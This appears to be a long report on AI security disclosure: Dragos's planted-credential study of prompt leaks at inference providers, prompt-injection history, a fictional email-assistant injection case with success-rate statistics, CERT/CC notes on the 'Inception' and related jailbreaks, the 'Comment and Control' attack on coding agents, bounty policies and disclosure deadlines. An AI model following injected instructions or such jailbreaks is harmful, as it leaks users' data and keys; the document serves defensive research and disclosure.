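From July to November 2026, researchers at the industrial security company Dragos planted credentials in prompts to find out what happens to a prompt after it leaves the customer. HD Moore, who created the hacking toolkit Metasploit, led the work. The team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services, and each prompt contained its own web links and credentials (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). The credentials included working AWS keys for empty accounts.

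The method depends on each secret being unique. Moore sent each one in a single request to a single provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. The secret existed nowhere else and nobody could plausibly guess it, so if someone opened the link or tried the key, they or their software must have read that prompt or a copy of it. The researchers could then look up the secret to find which model they had asked for, by what route and when.

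Requests often passed through several companies. A customer may send a request to an aggregator, which offers many models through one connection and passes each request to an inference provider that runs the model. Some providers pass it on again. Every company on the route can read the whole prompt. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that the researchers used error messages and image downloads to map about 2,000 routes, and that hundreds of these included a system they could not identify. To locate a leak, the researchers sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and watched which copies led to a break-in attempt.

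Dragos published the results on 19 November. Attackers had stolen data from at least three hosting providers, starting in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. Within hours they tried some of the keys. They searched the accounts for more passwords and tried to add their own users so they could return. They also tried to enable AI models in Bedrock, according to UA.News. The keys were used in tens of thousands of requests to AWS.

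The stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore inferred that the attackers were copying data where requests entered the provider's infrastructure, since attackers who read only the model's inputs would never have seen the rejected ones.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace that sends each request to the lowest-priced seller, sellers could keep customers' prompts by switching on ordinary logging. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) adds that the sellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections, trying to log in to the test servers one attempt at a time.

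The third finding concerned Zero Data Retention, a setting under which a provider should not routinely store prompts or answers after processing them. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of the requests that Dragos had marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes one link that somebody in China opened 24 days after Dragos sent it, and that several other devices opened later. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that another link turned up in a company's internal chat in China.

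The strength of this evidence depends on which secret someone used. A person who tries a stolen AWS key, searches for passwords and adds a new user is clearly an intruder. A visit to a link is more ambiguous, because a machine may have made it. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said in a notice on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and opened some of them automatically. It said it had found no sign, apart from those visits, that prompts or answers had reached third parties. This would explain many visits without any theft, but it would still mean that software had stored and used part of a prompt marked for no retention. Dragos also recorded large American providers returning to open links.

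The lack of an alarm doesn't show that a prompt stayed private, because someone who copied it for the source code it contained and ignored the planted keys wouldn't set one off. The study therefore shows that at least three providers were breached, but it doesn't give a rate for the industry. Techno-Science also points out that the study doesn't show that all providers leak. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied other customers' requests too, since the providers handled them alongside the bait. That inference is reasonable, but the planted keys can't confirm it.

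It is also hard to tell which company is at fault when several handled the same prompt. OpenRouter, a large aggregator, removed three unnamed providers and withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's offering of a particular model. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself and that some of the 125 labels were withdrawn as a precaution.

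ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* names the three removed providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but this is doubtful. Although all three published notices, Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that nothing in the report links those notices to the removals, and OpenRouter had not confirmed any names by 1 December.

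The notices describe quite different failures. Together AI said an AI coding agent had exposed a GitHub credential, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts from June and July. Phala said an attacker had taken over a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. Novita mistakenly sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax's own service from 28 May to 11 November. A customer who found that a planted link had been opened in China would have needed Novita's help to tell this mistake from a theft.

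Dragos sells security services and gains attention from a result like this. But its central evidence is fairly hard to dismiss, because OpenRouter worked with the researchers and then removed providers that earned it money. OpenRouter is also adapting the method for regular use. None of the breaches needed a new vulnerability in a named product, so a team waiting for a CVE record might never have seen one.

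### Model providers and governments

Some attacks leave traces only with the company that runs the model. A jailbreak, for example, may consist only of text typed into a hosted service, where only the provider has the logs. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group of spies had used its coding agent in a series of break-ins. The group had split the work into innocent-looking tasks and posed as a security company's testers. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, about two months before the report.

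The laboratories' reports have two large gaps. A laboratory can't watch people who download a model's weights and run them on their own computers, and its staff can overlook misuse that resembles ordinary work. Outsiders can hardly check the reports because the evidence is in private conversations. A laboratory may also want to appear vigilant or to persuade governments that its view of the danger is right. Threat-intelligence groups at large software companies are in a somewhat better position because they can compare activity across many customers. Microsoft's account of the LiteLLM, Kestra and RAGFlow intrusions came from such a group.

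Governments usually report new attacks later. CISA adds a vulnerability to its KEV catalogue when it has evidence of exploitation in the wild, so the catalogue is a reliable list of observed attacks but a poor place to learn of new techniques. In October 2026, joint guidance from CISA and its counterparts in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom described attacks on an organisation's supply of tokens, the small units of text by which providers measure and charge for use. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* defines "denial-of-tokens" as using up the supply or triggering usage limits so that legitimate users lose access, and "denial-of-wallet" as running up the bill, for example with queries that make a model repeatedly process its own output.

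Nine months earlier, Stevens had published his logs of people searching for free models. Those people committed a different offence because they wanted the models for themselves, but the owner would have faced the same bill. Government agencies have no product to sell and can draw on intelligence that companies lack. However, they may keep the most interesting part of it secret, and five governments need time to agree on a text.

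### Two attacks with their dates

Researchers were the first to report indirect prompt injection. When Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, the known cases were direct. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect kind in a preprint posted on 23 February 2023. OWASP included it in the first full version of its list of risks 159 days later, on 1 August 2023. The CWE entry for prompt injection followed in November 2024, about 21 months after the preprint.

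Findings about specific products came at very different speeds. Greshake's group showed the attack against Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, got its public record on 11 June 2025, 839 days after the preprint. That figure overstates the delay, because Copilot did not go on general sale to companies until November 2023. The lag from that date was about 19 months, which is still long for a product that reads email, given that the technique was public before Copilot went on sale. Microsoft said it knew of no customer whom attackers had harmed through EchoLeak, so this history includes no observed attack.

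The first real theft by indirect injection is hard to date because the malicious instruction may sit in an email that nobody reopens, and there may be no record of why the assistant followed it.

The order of events was different for poisoned packages. In February 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan showed how a method called dependency confusion could trick companies' computers into installing a stranger's code. An attacker uploads a package to a public registry under the same name as a company's private package, and the installation program picks the public one.

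PyTorch, a framework widely used to train models, was attacked with this method about 22 months later. Its test versions, the "nightly builds", relied on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted itself. Someone uploaded a malicious torchtriton to PyPI, and people who installed a nightly build on Linux with the standard tool between 25 and 30 December 2022 could receive it. PyTorch published a warning on 31 December, six days after the attack began. MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI had listed supply-chain compromise as a technique since 2021.

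PyTorch's maintainers learned only from the attack itself that the nightly builds were vulnerable to the method. Six days is quick compared with 839, but anyone who installed the package on the first day had already lost their files. Similarly, according to Business Today's *AI’s Weakest Link*, researchers disclosed in February 2024 about a hundred models on Hugging Face that would run an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them. By then, people could already have downloaded them.

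The LiteLLM case suggests that the date a key is exposed can matter more than the date an attack is first reported. After the malicious releases of March 2026, another appeared on PyPI on 21 October. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* traces it to a master key that was posted in a public code repository in May and never cancelled. The project had also loosened its release checks that same week. A user reported the theft of provider keys from LiteLLM's database on the project's issue tracker, and LiteLLM later published its own account of the cause. The key had been public for about five months before the attack, and anyone scanning the repository could have found it.

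### The sources compared

The leads and lags below are rough, since they rest on a small number of cases.

| Source | Typical lead or lag | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints and conference talks | First on techniques, often by months or years; late or silent on observed attacks | Novel and striking results; success in the laboratory |
| Independent researchers' blogs | Often first on affected products, and can appear the same day | Attention; little checking before publication |
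| Security firms' blogs | Often first on observed attacks, within days or months | Attacks that their products stop or their customers suffer |
| Makers' and GitHub advisories | Usually after the technique is public; six days after the attack began at PyTorch, and 839 days after the preprint for EchoLeak | Faults that the maker accepts and can fix |
| Mailing lists such as oss-security | At most 14 days after a flaw reaches the lists under embargo | Open-source software; important messages among many minor ones |
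| Honeypots and planted credentials | Alarms within seconds or hours of a theft; publication after days (hrbrmstr) or about four months after the earliest breach (Dragos) | Automated attacks, and thieves who use what they steal |
| Laboratories' and threat-intelligence reports | First on misuse of hosted models; about two months after detection in Anthropic's case | Private evidence; the company's reputation and policy aims |
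| Government alerts and guidance | Usually after private reports, sometimes by many months | Caution, secrecy and attacks that affect many organisations |

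## Reporting a flaw to the maker of an AI product

Suppose a travel agency uses Flowyard, the fictional agent builder, to make an assistant that answers customers' emails. The assistant runs on a model that the agency rents from a large AI laboratory. A security researcher opens two customer accounts of her own and finds that a sentence in an email from one account can make the assistant forward the other account's bookings to an outside address.

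She would normally follow the same coordinated disclosure steps as the researcher who found Flowyard's code flaw, from a private report to a fix and a public advisory that credits her. If the maker never answers, or if several makers' products have the same flaw, she can bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. AI complicates nearly every step, starting with choosing whom to tell.

### Finding the right recipient

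A researcher usually looks first for security.txt, a file on a company's website that can list an address for reports. She may also find a disclosure policy, which tells outsiders what they may test, which flaws they can report and sometimes how soon the company will answer. A policy that offers money for valid reports is a bug bounty. Many companies run their bounties through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd.

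Three companies contributed to the travel assistant, and each could plausibly blame another. The laboratory might answer that models normally follow text in a prompt, and that the agency shouldn't have given this one access to every customer's bookings. Flowyard's maker might blame the model's response to the text and the agency's choice of permissions. The agency may employ nobody who understands the report. Yet all three can help address the flaw, and the agency can cut off the assistant's access to other customers' bookings the same afternoon.

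The researcher should probably tell the agency first, because its customers are at risk and it can act fastest. She should also tell Flowyard's maker, since other companies may have built similar assistants. It makes sense to tell the laboratory too if the same sentence works in unrelated products. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) recommend in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that companies like the agency or Flowyard's maker either forward such reports to the model's provider or name the AI services they depend on, so that researchers know where else to report the flaw.

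### Reproducing an attack that works some of the time

An engineer can usually reproduce a reported code flaw by sending the same input. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so an injected sentence may succeed in one run and fail in the next. An engineer who tries it only once may see it fail and close the report. Five of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding some AI flaws. Meta's policy, for example, excludes those that "cannot consistently be reproduced".

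The researcher can deal with this by reporting a success rate over repeated trials. She needs to give the exact text, the model's name and version, the date, any settings that control randomness, the tools connected to the model, and the result of every trial, including the failures. Each trial should start in a fresh conversation so that earlier text can't influence it. She has to define success before she starts, preferably as something she can observe outside the model. For example, an email arriving at her test address is better evidence than the assistant's statement that it sent one, which may be false.

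Suppose she sends her email 50 times and the bookings arrive in 12 of the 50 trials, or 24 per cent. After Flowyard's maker releases a fix, she repeats the test and the bookings arrive in 2 of 50 trials, or 4 per cent.

The attack almost certainly became less reliable. If nothing had changed between the two tests, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance less than 1 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). The size of the improvement is much less certain because each test had only 50 trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the attack's success rate was about 14 to 37 per cent before the fix and about 1 to 13 per cent after it.

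An attacker can also try more than once. If each email has an independent 4 per cent chance of success, someone who sends 17 has an even chance of getting at least one through, and someone who sends 50 has a chance of about 87 per cent. Before the fix, three emails were enough for a better than even chance. The fix therefore slows the attacker down and perhaps makes the attack easier to notice, but an assistant that reads mail from strangers all day is still vulnerable. Even a result of 0 in 50 wouldn't prove that the flaw was gone, because an attack with a true success rate of nearly 6 per cent would produce that result about one time in twenty.

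The two tests don't show what caused the improvement. The laboratory might have updated its model in the same week, in which case Flowyard's fix may have done nothing. To check, the maker could run the old and new versions of Flowyard side by side on the same day with the same model.

They are also weak evidence about other wordings, since a paraphrase might bring the rate back to 24 per cent. So she should keep some variants to herself until the fix is ready, then try those too.

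Finally, how often the model obeys an injected sentence can differ from how often it causes harm. The maker might have left the model unchanged and limited the assistant's access to the bookings of whoever wrote the email. The model could then still obey the injected sentence in 12 of 50 trials without leaking anyone else's data. This would be the better repair, but a test that only counted how often the model obeyed would not detect it.

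Makers and researchers can easily disagree about such numbers, and the maker currently usually decides. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes adding automated checks of reported flaws and a panel to settle disputes to an adapted disclosure process. A panel would help most where the maker stands to benefit from judging a 4 per cent success rate acceptable.

### Repairing a hosted service

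When Flowyard's maker fixes its software, customers get a new numbered version and can check whether they have it. The laboratory, however, can change its hosted model, the filters around it or its standing instructions at any time, and outsiders may not notice. A customer who hears nothing has no reason to search old logs for signs of theft. If the attack stops working, the researcher can't easily tell whether the flaw was repaired, an unrelated update blocked the attack, or the latest attempts failed by chance.

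Whoever finds a flaw often ends up telling the public about it. The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection* reports that on 20 November 2026 the security firm NebuSec published an attack on Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. A malicious web page could extract a user's private conversations and stored memories without triggering a request for approval, and the researchers could extend the attack to the credentials for the user's connected accounts. NebuSec said Muse's team had fixed every weakness it described. The attack was a laboratory demonstration with no known victims, but users learned of the weaknesses because an outside firm chose to write about them.

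How long a researcher should wait before publishing is a separate argument, and a harder one when customers cannot see whether a fix exists.

### Bringing in a coordinator

CERT/CC is part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 the institute began setting up the AI Security Incident Response Team to deal with AI flaws. The team's leaders described its first months in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

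Some of the AI cases that reach CERT/CC are quite conventional. In early 2025, it published notes on unsafe deserialisation in PyTorch Lightning, a training framework, and on a flaw in PandasAI, a data-analysis tool, that let a prompt injection run arbitrary Python code. A maker that responds to the report can reproduce such a flaw and change the code. In March 2026, CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) described a command injection flaw in a framework for autonomous agents, which an attacker could trigger through a chat prompt or other outside content. CERT/CC published the note even though it had obtained neither a patch nor a statement from the maker. A coordinator can't force a maker to act, but users who read its note can at least take the software off the internet or stop giving it text from untrusted sources.

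A flaw is harder to report when it affects many makers' products. Two researchers, David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle, each reported a jailbreak that worked on most of the leading chatbots, with almost the same wording for each chatbot. In Kuzsmar's, called "Inception", the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scene and then a second scene inside it, where the usual restrictions supposedly don't apply. In Liddle's, the user asks the model how it should *not* reply to a request, then alternates between forbidden questions and ordinary ones.

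CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) records how the makers responded. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days' notice and X had 17. If the researchers had told only one maker, and that maker had announced its fix, attackers would have learned what to try on the others.

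DeepSeek was the only one of the seven with a statement in the note. It replied that the model had made up the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example, so nothing had leaked, and that it considered the matter a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. The note lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak but also includes DeepSeek's chatbot among the affected services. Both entries make sense if one accepts DeepSeek's view that a jailbreak isn't a vulnerability, but they would confuse a customer reading the note.

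CERT/CC recorded that it had received no statement from the other six makers, but wrote in its summary that various makers had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. It didn't say which makers did so, what they changed or how often the attacks worked afterwards, so a company choosing between these chatbots could learn very little from the summary.

An earlier case with a single maker ended similarly. On 16 December 2024, CERT/CC told OpenAI about another jailbreak of ChatGPT, according to Cullen, who wrote CERT/CC's note on it. OpenAI mitigated the problem. In a general statement about making its models safer, it thanked the reporter but didn't explain the change.

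CERT/CC's main advantage is that it can look for the same flaw across makers. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the institute's AI response team, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people often report a flaw to one company without checking whether others share it. The institute now also receives reports through FLARE-AI, a shared form for AI flaws. CERT/CC can then contact the affected makers, including companies that have built someone else's model into their own products, and publish a note that reaches their users.

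### What makers say they accept

For a USENIX Security 2026 study, Piao and colleagues collected the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors to find out what researchers can expect when they report a flaw directly to an AI company. They took the vendors from the market-research company Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, and looked for policies in security.txt files, on bounty platforms and through web searches. The latest changes they recorded date from August 2025.

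The study found no reporting channel at 96 vendors, or 36 per cent. Another 40 per cent ran a bug bounty, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 21 vendors offered little more than an address. Only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks.

Companies that provide models did much better. Only 8 per cent had no reporting channel, and 48 per cent mentioned AI flaws. Makers of data-science and machine-learning platforms did worst, with 68 per cent lacking a channel. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find such products harder to reach than a public chatbot, but the campaigns against exposed Ray servers suggest that this offers little protection.

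The policies that do discuss AI flaws accept some types far more readily than others:

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (reconstructing or stealing a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and the study's figure of 27 per cent acceptance for jailbreaks represents only three mentions out of eleven. Still, it is fairly clear that vendors accept a flaw when someone describes it as a breach of ordinary security, as 91 per cent of such mentions were in scope. The researcher with the travel assistant would therefore do better to write "a stranger can read other customers' bookings" than "I jailbroke your model", even if both are true.

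Eight vendors said they excluded flaws that had too little demonstrable impact, and seven said they did so because the model was behaving as expected. Google says in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. Google's first reason holds only for a bare chatbot. Its second explains why a maker might not want to pay for every new wording of a jailbreak, but it is a weak reason for not wanting reports of them.

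Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive** vendors (46, or 17 per cent) say how they will treat AI flaws. Nine of them actively encourage reports and explain their rules in detail, 29 simply add AI products or types of attack to an existing list, and eight direct reports to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- **Silent** vendors (115, or 44 per cent) have a policy or contact that doesn't address AI flaws. They may still accept such reports. Cursor was in this group, yet it had published an advisory for a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent.
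- **Restrictive** vendors (103, or 39 per cent) are mostly the 96 with no channel. The other seven explicitly refuse reports of AI flaws.

The study also compared the policies with publicly reported incidents and academic research. It used 320 incidents involving 47 of the vendors, drawn from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on press reports, and papers from four security conferences. (The abstract gives 260 papers, while the method section and the poster by Piao, Li and Woods (2026) give 359.) Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The policies and the papers both concentrated on technical attacks.

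This mismatch is real but easy to overstate, because journalists notice a chatbot's offensive answer more readily than a theft of data, and a company may handle offensive answers through a safety team that the study couldn't observe. The clearest sign of delay is in model extraction. Researchers published the first such attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly put it in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The study's date for prompt injection is less convincing, because it has the software company Asana accepting reports of it in 2020, two years before Willison named the technique.

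### Bug bounties at the main laboratories

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic were among the nine vendors that actively encouraged reports in 2025. Google had a separate reward programme for abuse risks, which it said were often inherent to a product's features. Microsoft published its own severity table for AI flaws and changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study. Meta listed the factors that reduce a payment, such as an attack gaining only limited internal access. Anthropic asked for reports about the safety of its models and had extended its bounty to the safeguards meant to stop jailbreaks.

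OpenAI, by contrast, sent reports about its models' behaviour to a separate channel that offered no reward, on the grounds that such issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". It already held this position in December 2023, when the Zero Day Initiative, which coordinates and publishes other researchers' findings, reported a way to make ChatGPT describe people or things in a picture that its rules told it not to discuss. OpenAI answered the same day that this type of flaw was outside its bounty, and the Zero Day Initiative published its own advisory.

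OpenAI is right that bounties work best for discrete faults. A company that pays for each jailbreak may receive endless variations and learn little from most of them. Anthropic's approach makes sense if it wants to find the few attacks that defeat its safeguards across many topics, because those attacks can lead to a better safeguard even when no single fix is final.

Bounty rewards show no agreement on how much AI flaws matter. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty offered the same rewards as for other flaws, nine offered more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four offered less. No program offered more for an AI flaw than its highest reward for a traditional one.

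### Flaws that makers paid for but did not announce

In 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published an attack he called "Comment and Control". According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. These coding agents can all run inside GitHub Actions, a service that starts programs automatically when something happens in a code repository. An attacker could put instructions in a comment, and an agent that read it could hand over API keys and access tokens.

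The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic paid a bounty of $100, GitHub (which Microsoft owns) paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of the three published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier.

The maker could not quickly fix this product for everyone, as it could a hosted chatbot, because developers often "pin" a component, meaning they set their software to keep using one particular version. Guan told The Register, in an interview that ThreatCluster reposted, that he knew some users had pinned vulnerable versions, and that without an advisory they "may never know they are vulnerable". Attackers could still learn about the flaw from his blog post.

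Rankiteo's *AI vendors' response to security flaws*, a summary of press coverage, says AI vendors often dismiss flaws in their own tools as "expected behavior" or "by-design risks". This defence has some merit, because no version of an agent can be completely safe if a developer lets it read strangers' comments while it holds valuable keys. According to Rankiteo, Anthropic did update its documentation, which would help new users, but few existing users reread a manual without a reason. Rankiteo also reports that Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. It is hard to see why a flaw with that score deserved $100 and no notice to users.

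Other makers have announced similar flaws. GitLab, a code-hosting company, has a public record under the CWE entry for prompt injection. In it, GitLab describes a flaw that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue, lists the affected versions and thanks the person who reported it through HackerOne. Amazon has a record under the same entry for its Strands agent tools, in which a crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person approves code before it runs. The record shows that users need version 0.8.5 or later.

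Google has since decided to publish some of the reports it pays for. According to *Expanding Transparency*, its main bounty programme will automatically publish reports that are submitted on or after 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more. Google will wait at least 30 days after the fix and at least seven days after paying the reward and telling the researcher. Reports from special events or grants that may involve unreleased products are exempt. Researchers can stay anonymous and suggest edits before publication. Google expects the first reports to appear in early 2027.

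The rule will give defenders detailed accounts of serious flaws that they might otherwise never see. It would probably not have helped with Comment and Control, because Google paid only $1,337 for that flaw, according to Rankiteo, which is far below the threshold. The 30 days also start only when Google fixes a flaw, so a fault that Google regards as inherent to a feature could stay unpublished for ever. Google's Chrome programme already publishes all reported security vulnerabilities after a delay, and Google hopes other companies will disclose all rewarded reports, which is more than its new rule requires.

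### Legal protection for people who test in good faith

A researcher who tries to make someone else's software misbehave may break its terms of service, and possibly the law. Many disclosure policies therefore contain a "safe harbour", which HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* defines as a statement that the organisation authorises good-faith security research and won't take legal action over it.

For a long time such statements were poorly suited to AI testing. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but almost a year later few had done so, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* criticized the companies' terms of service for prohibiting independent safety research, so that someone who jailbroke a chatbot to measure a danger risked a ban or a lawsuit. More than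 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour. A ban alone can stop a project, since a researcher can't measure success rates on a service that has closed her account.

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that companies can adopt to authorise AI testing. HackerOne runs bug bounties and gains when more companies invite testers, but the standard meets a real need. According to CyberScoop, the standard builds on a change in the US Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research. HackerOne had pressed the department to explain how that policy applies to AI systems. The answer matters most for tests of harmful or biased output, which may not be a security flaw in the usual sense.

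HackerOne's standard is voluntary and protects a researcher only from the companies that adopt it. A company's promise doesn't bind a prosecutor or another company whose system the test happens to reach. The researcher with the travel assistant would need permission from the agency, Flowyard's maker and the laboratory to be reasonably safe from all three. She can reduce her risk by using only her own accounts, as she did, and by stopping once she has shown that the fault exists.

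Whether she is offered a safe harbour depends heavily on which organisation she reports to. Piao and colleagues found one in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18 per cent of those that didn't. The laboratory would quite likely offer her one, but the travel agency, which holds the customers' data, may not have a disclosure policy.

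## How long a flaw should stay secret

The researcher who found Flowyard's code flaw named a publication date when she reported it. For years the best-known deadline was the 90 days given to makers by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. On 13 November 2026 Project Zero announced that it would shorten this deadline in stages. Three days later, Anthropic announced a shorter deadline of its own.

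The usual argument for a disclosure window has three premises:

1. The maker needs time to write, test and release a fix.
2. Nobody else is likely to find the flaw during that time.
3. Attackers need time to turn a released fix into an exploit, so users have a chance to install it first.

Telling the maker privately and waiting protects users better than publishing at once if the maker needs time to write a fix, the flaw stays unknown to others for months, and attackers are slow to turn a fix into an exploit. Makers still need time, but the other two assumptions became much harder to believe in 2026.

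### Whether someone else will find it

In late April 2026 a security researcher told a company that its website accepted forged payment confirmations, which let customers take goods without paying. The company replied that he was the eleventh person to report this in about six weeks. He hasn't named the company because the flaw was still open when he wrote about it, so outsiders can't check the story. People are also more likely to tell such stories when the number is surprising, so this case may not be typical.

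Broader figures support this. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, though this doesn't mean that each flaw is 15 times as likely to have a second finder. If duplicates are rare and people search independently, doubling the rate at which they find each flaw roughly quadruples the duplicates, so a fourfold rise in the rate would be enough to explain the increase.

In a comment titled *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026), the kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau wrote that the Linux kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day in about two years. Most of the recent reports were correct. The list was also getting duplicates every day, which he said had never happened before.

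A simple model shows how much a shorter window might help. Suppose other people find a flaw at a constant average rate of r per day, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them finds it within T days is then 1 − exp(−rT). The rates in this illustration are invented:

| Rate r (finds per day) | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
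| 0.001 | 1% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 7% | 26% | 45% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 95% | 99.8% | 99.99% |

Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 makes the most difference in the middle row. In the top row, the flaw would probably have stayed secret even with a 90-day window, and in the bottom row even 30 days is far too long. The payment flaw had a higher rate of rediscovery than the bottom row. Ten more reports arrived in the six weeks after the first, or about 0.24 a day, which gives an 81 per cent chance of a second finder within a week.

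The formula counts everyone who finds the flaw, including many honest people. If one finder in ten would misuse it, a total rate of 0.01 a day means a rate of 0.001 for attackers, and the chance that an attacker finds the flaw within 90 days is about 9 per cent. Nobody knows the real proportion, because attackers don't report what they find. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, since many people may start searching on the day a better model comes out. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the kernel's security team has found that several researchers using AI discover the same bugs, "often on the same day".

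The Linux kernel's maintainers have therefore made it a rule that anyone who used AI to find a bug must treat it as public (*Security bugs*, in the kernel documentation). Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, wrote that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret" and that handling them on a private list wastes everyone's time (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*).

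That may be right for the kernel, which many people search with the same tools, but it is less clearly right for a small agent builder. Dahlman usefully distinguishes a flaw that someone found by running a small free model on a desktop computer from one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Anyone can repeat the cheap search, but for now only a few organisations would pay for the expensive one. There is also some evidence that people don't constantly report the same flaws. In the mailing-list thread that Dahlman had joined, a company called ROI AI said it had sent about a dozen reports to one major project and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. But ROI AI was writing from a sales address, and a dozen reports is a small sample.

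### How quickly a fix becomes an exploit

Project Zero used to hold back technical details for 30 days after a fix, so that users could install it. In *Policy and Disclosure*, which announces the team's new rules, Silvanovich (2026) says this delay no longer means much because a language model can help an attacker work out the flaw from the patch. She suggests assuming that attackers need no time at all, which she calls "a reasonable, though imperfect" model of their behaviour.

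Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* likewise describes turning a patch into an exploit as mechanical analysis that models excel at. The researcher with the payment flaw tried this on a set of fixes to React, a popular tool for building websites. AI did most of the work, and he had an exploit in 30 minutes. It could only crash his own test application, and a more damaging attack would have needed more work. Still, the attacks on Langflow within a day of its advisory suggest that criminals can be nearly as quick.

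A flaw in an AI platform can become known even earlier if the platform's developers work in public. Project Zero (2019) considers a public change to source code usually equivalent to disclosure, even if the change isn't labelled as a security fix. An attacker who watches the repository may therefore see the fix before a new version is available to install.

### Whether makers can fix flaws in time

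The evidence on how quickly makers fix flaws looks contradictory. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Silvanovich wrote on X that volunteer projects had fixed all but one of the bugs Project Zero reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, and that the other took 31. By contrast, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November and knew of patches for only 629 of those flaws, or 12 per cent.

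By 22 May, 1,596 flaws had been reported and 97 patched, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The patched share has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws with no known patch has grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

These totals need careful interpretation. Many of the reports are recent, and maintainers will decide that some of the flaws aren't worth fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without having an outside firm check them, so some may be mistaken. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic also removed duplicates of its own findings from the November count, which makes the two dates harder to compare.

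The gap between the two teams is most likely due to the number of reports they send. Project Zero sends fewer, each with a demonstrated effect on security, and a volunteer can deal with one in a month. Thousands of reports would take longer, even if each were just as good.

Part of the delay also comes before any deadline starts. Human review limits how many findings Anthropic can pass on, and the company says many confirmed flaws are still waiting to be reported. Other people can find those flaws before the maker knows there is anything to fix.

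### The new deadlines

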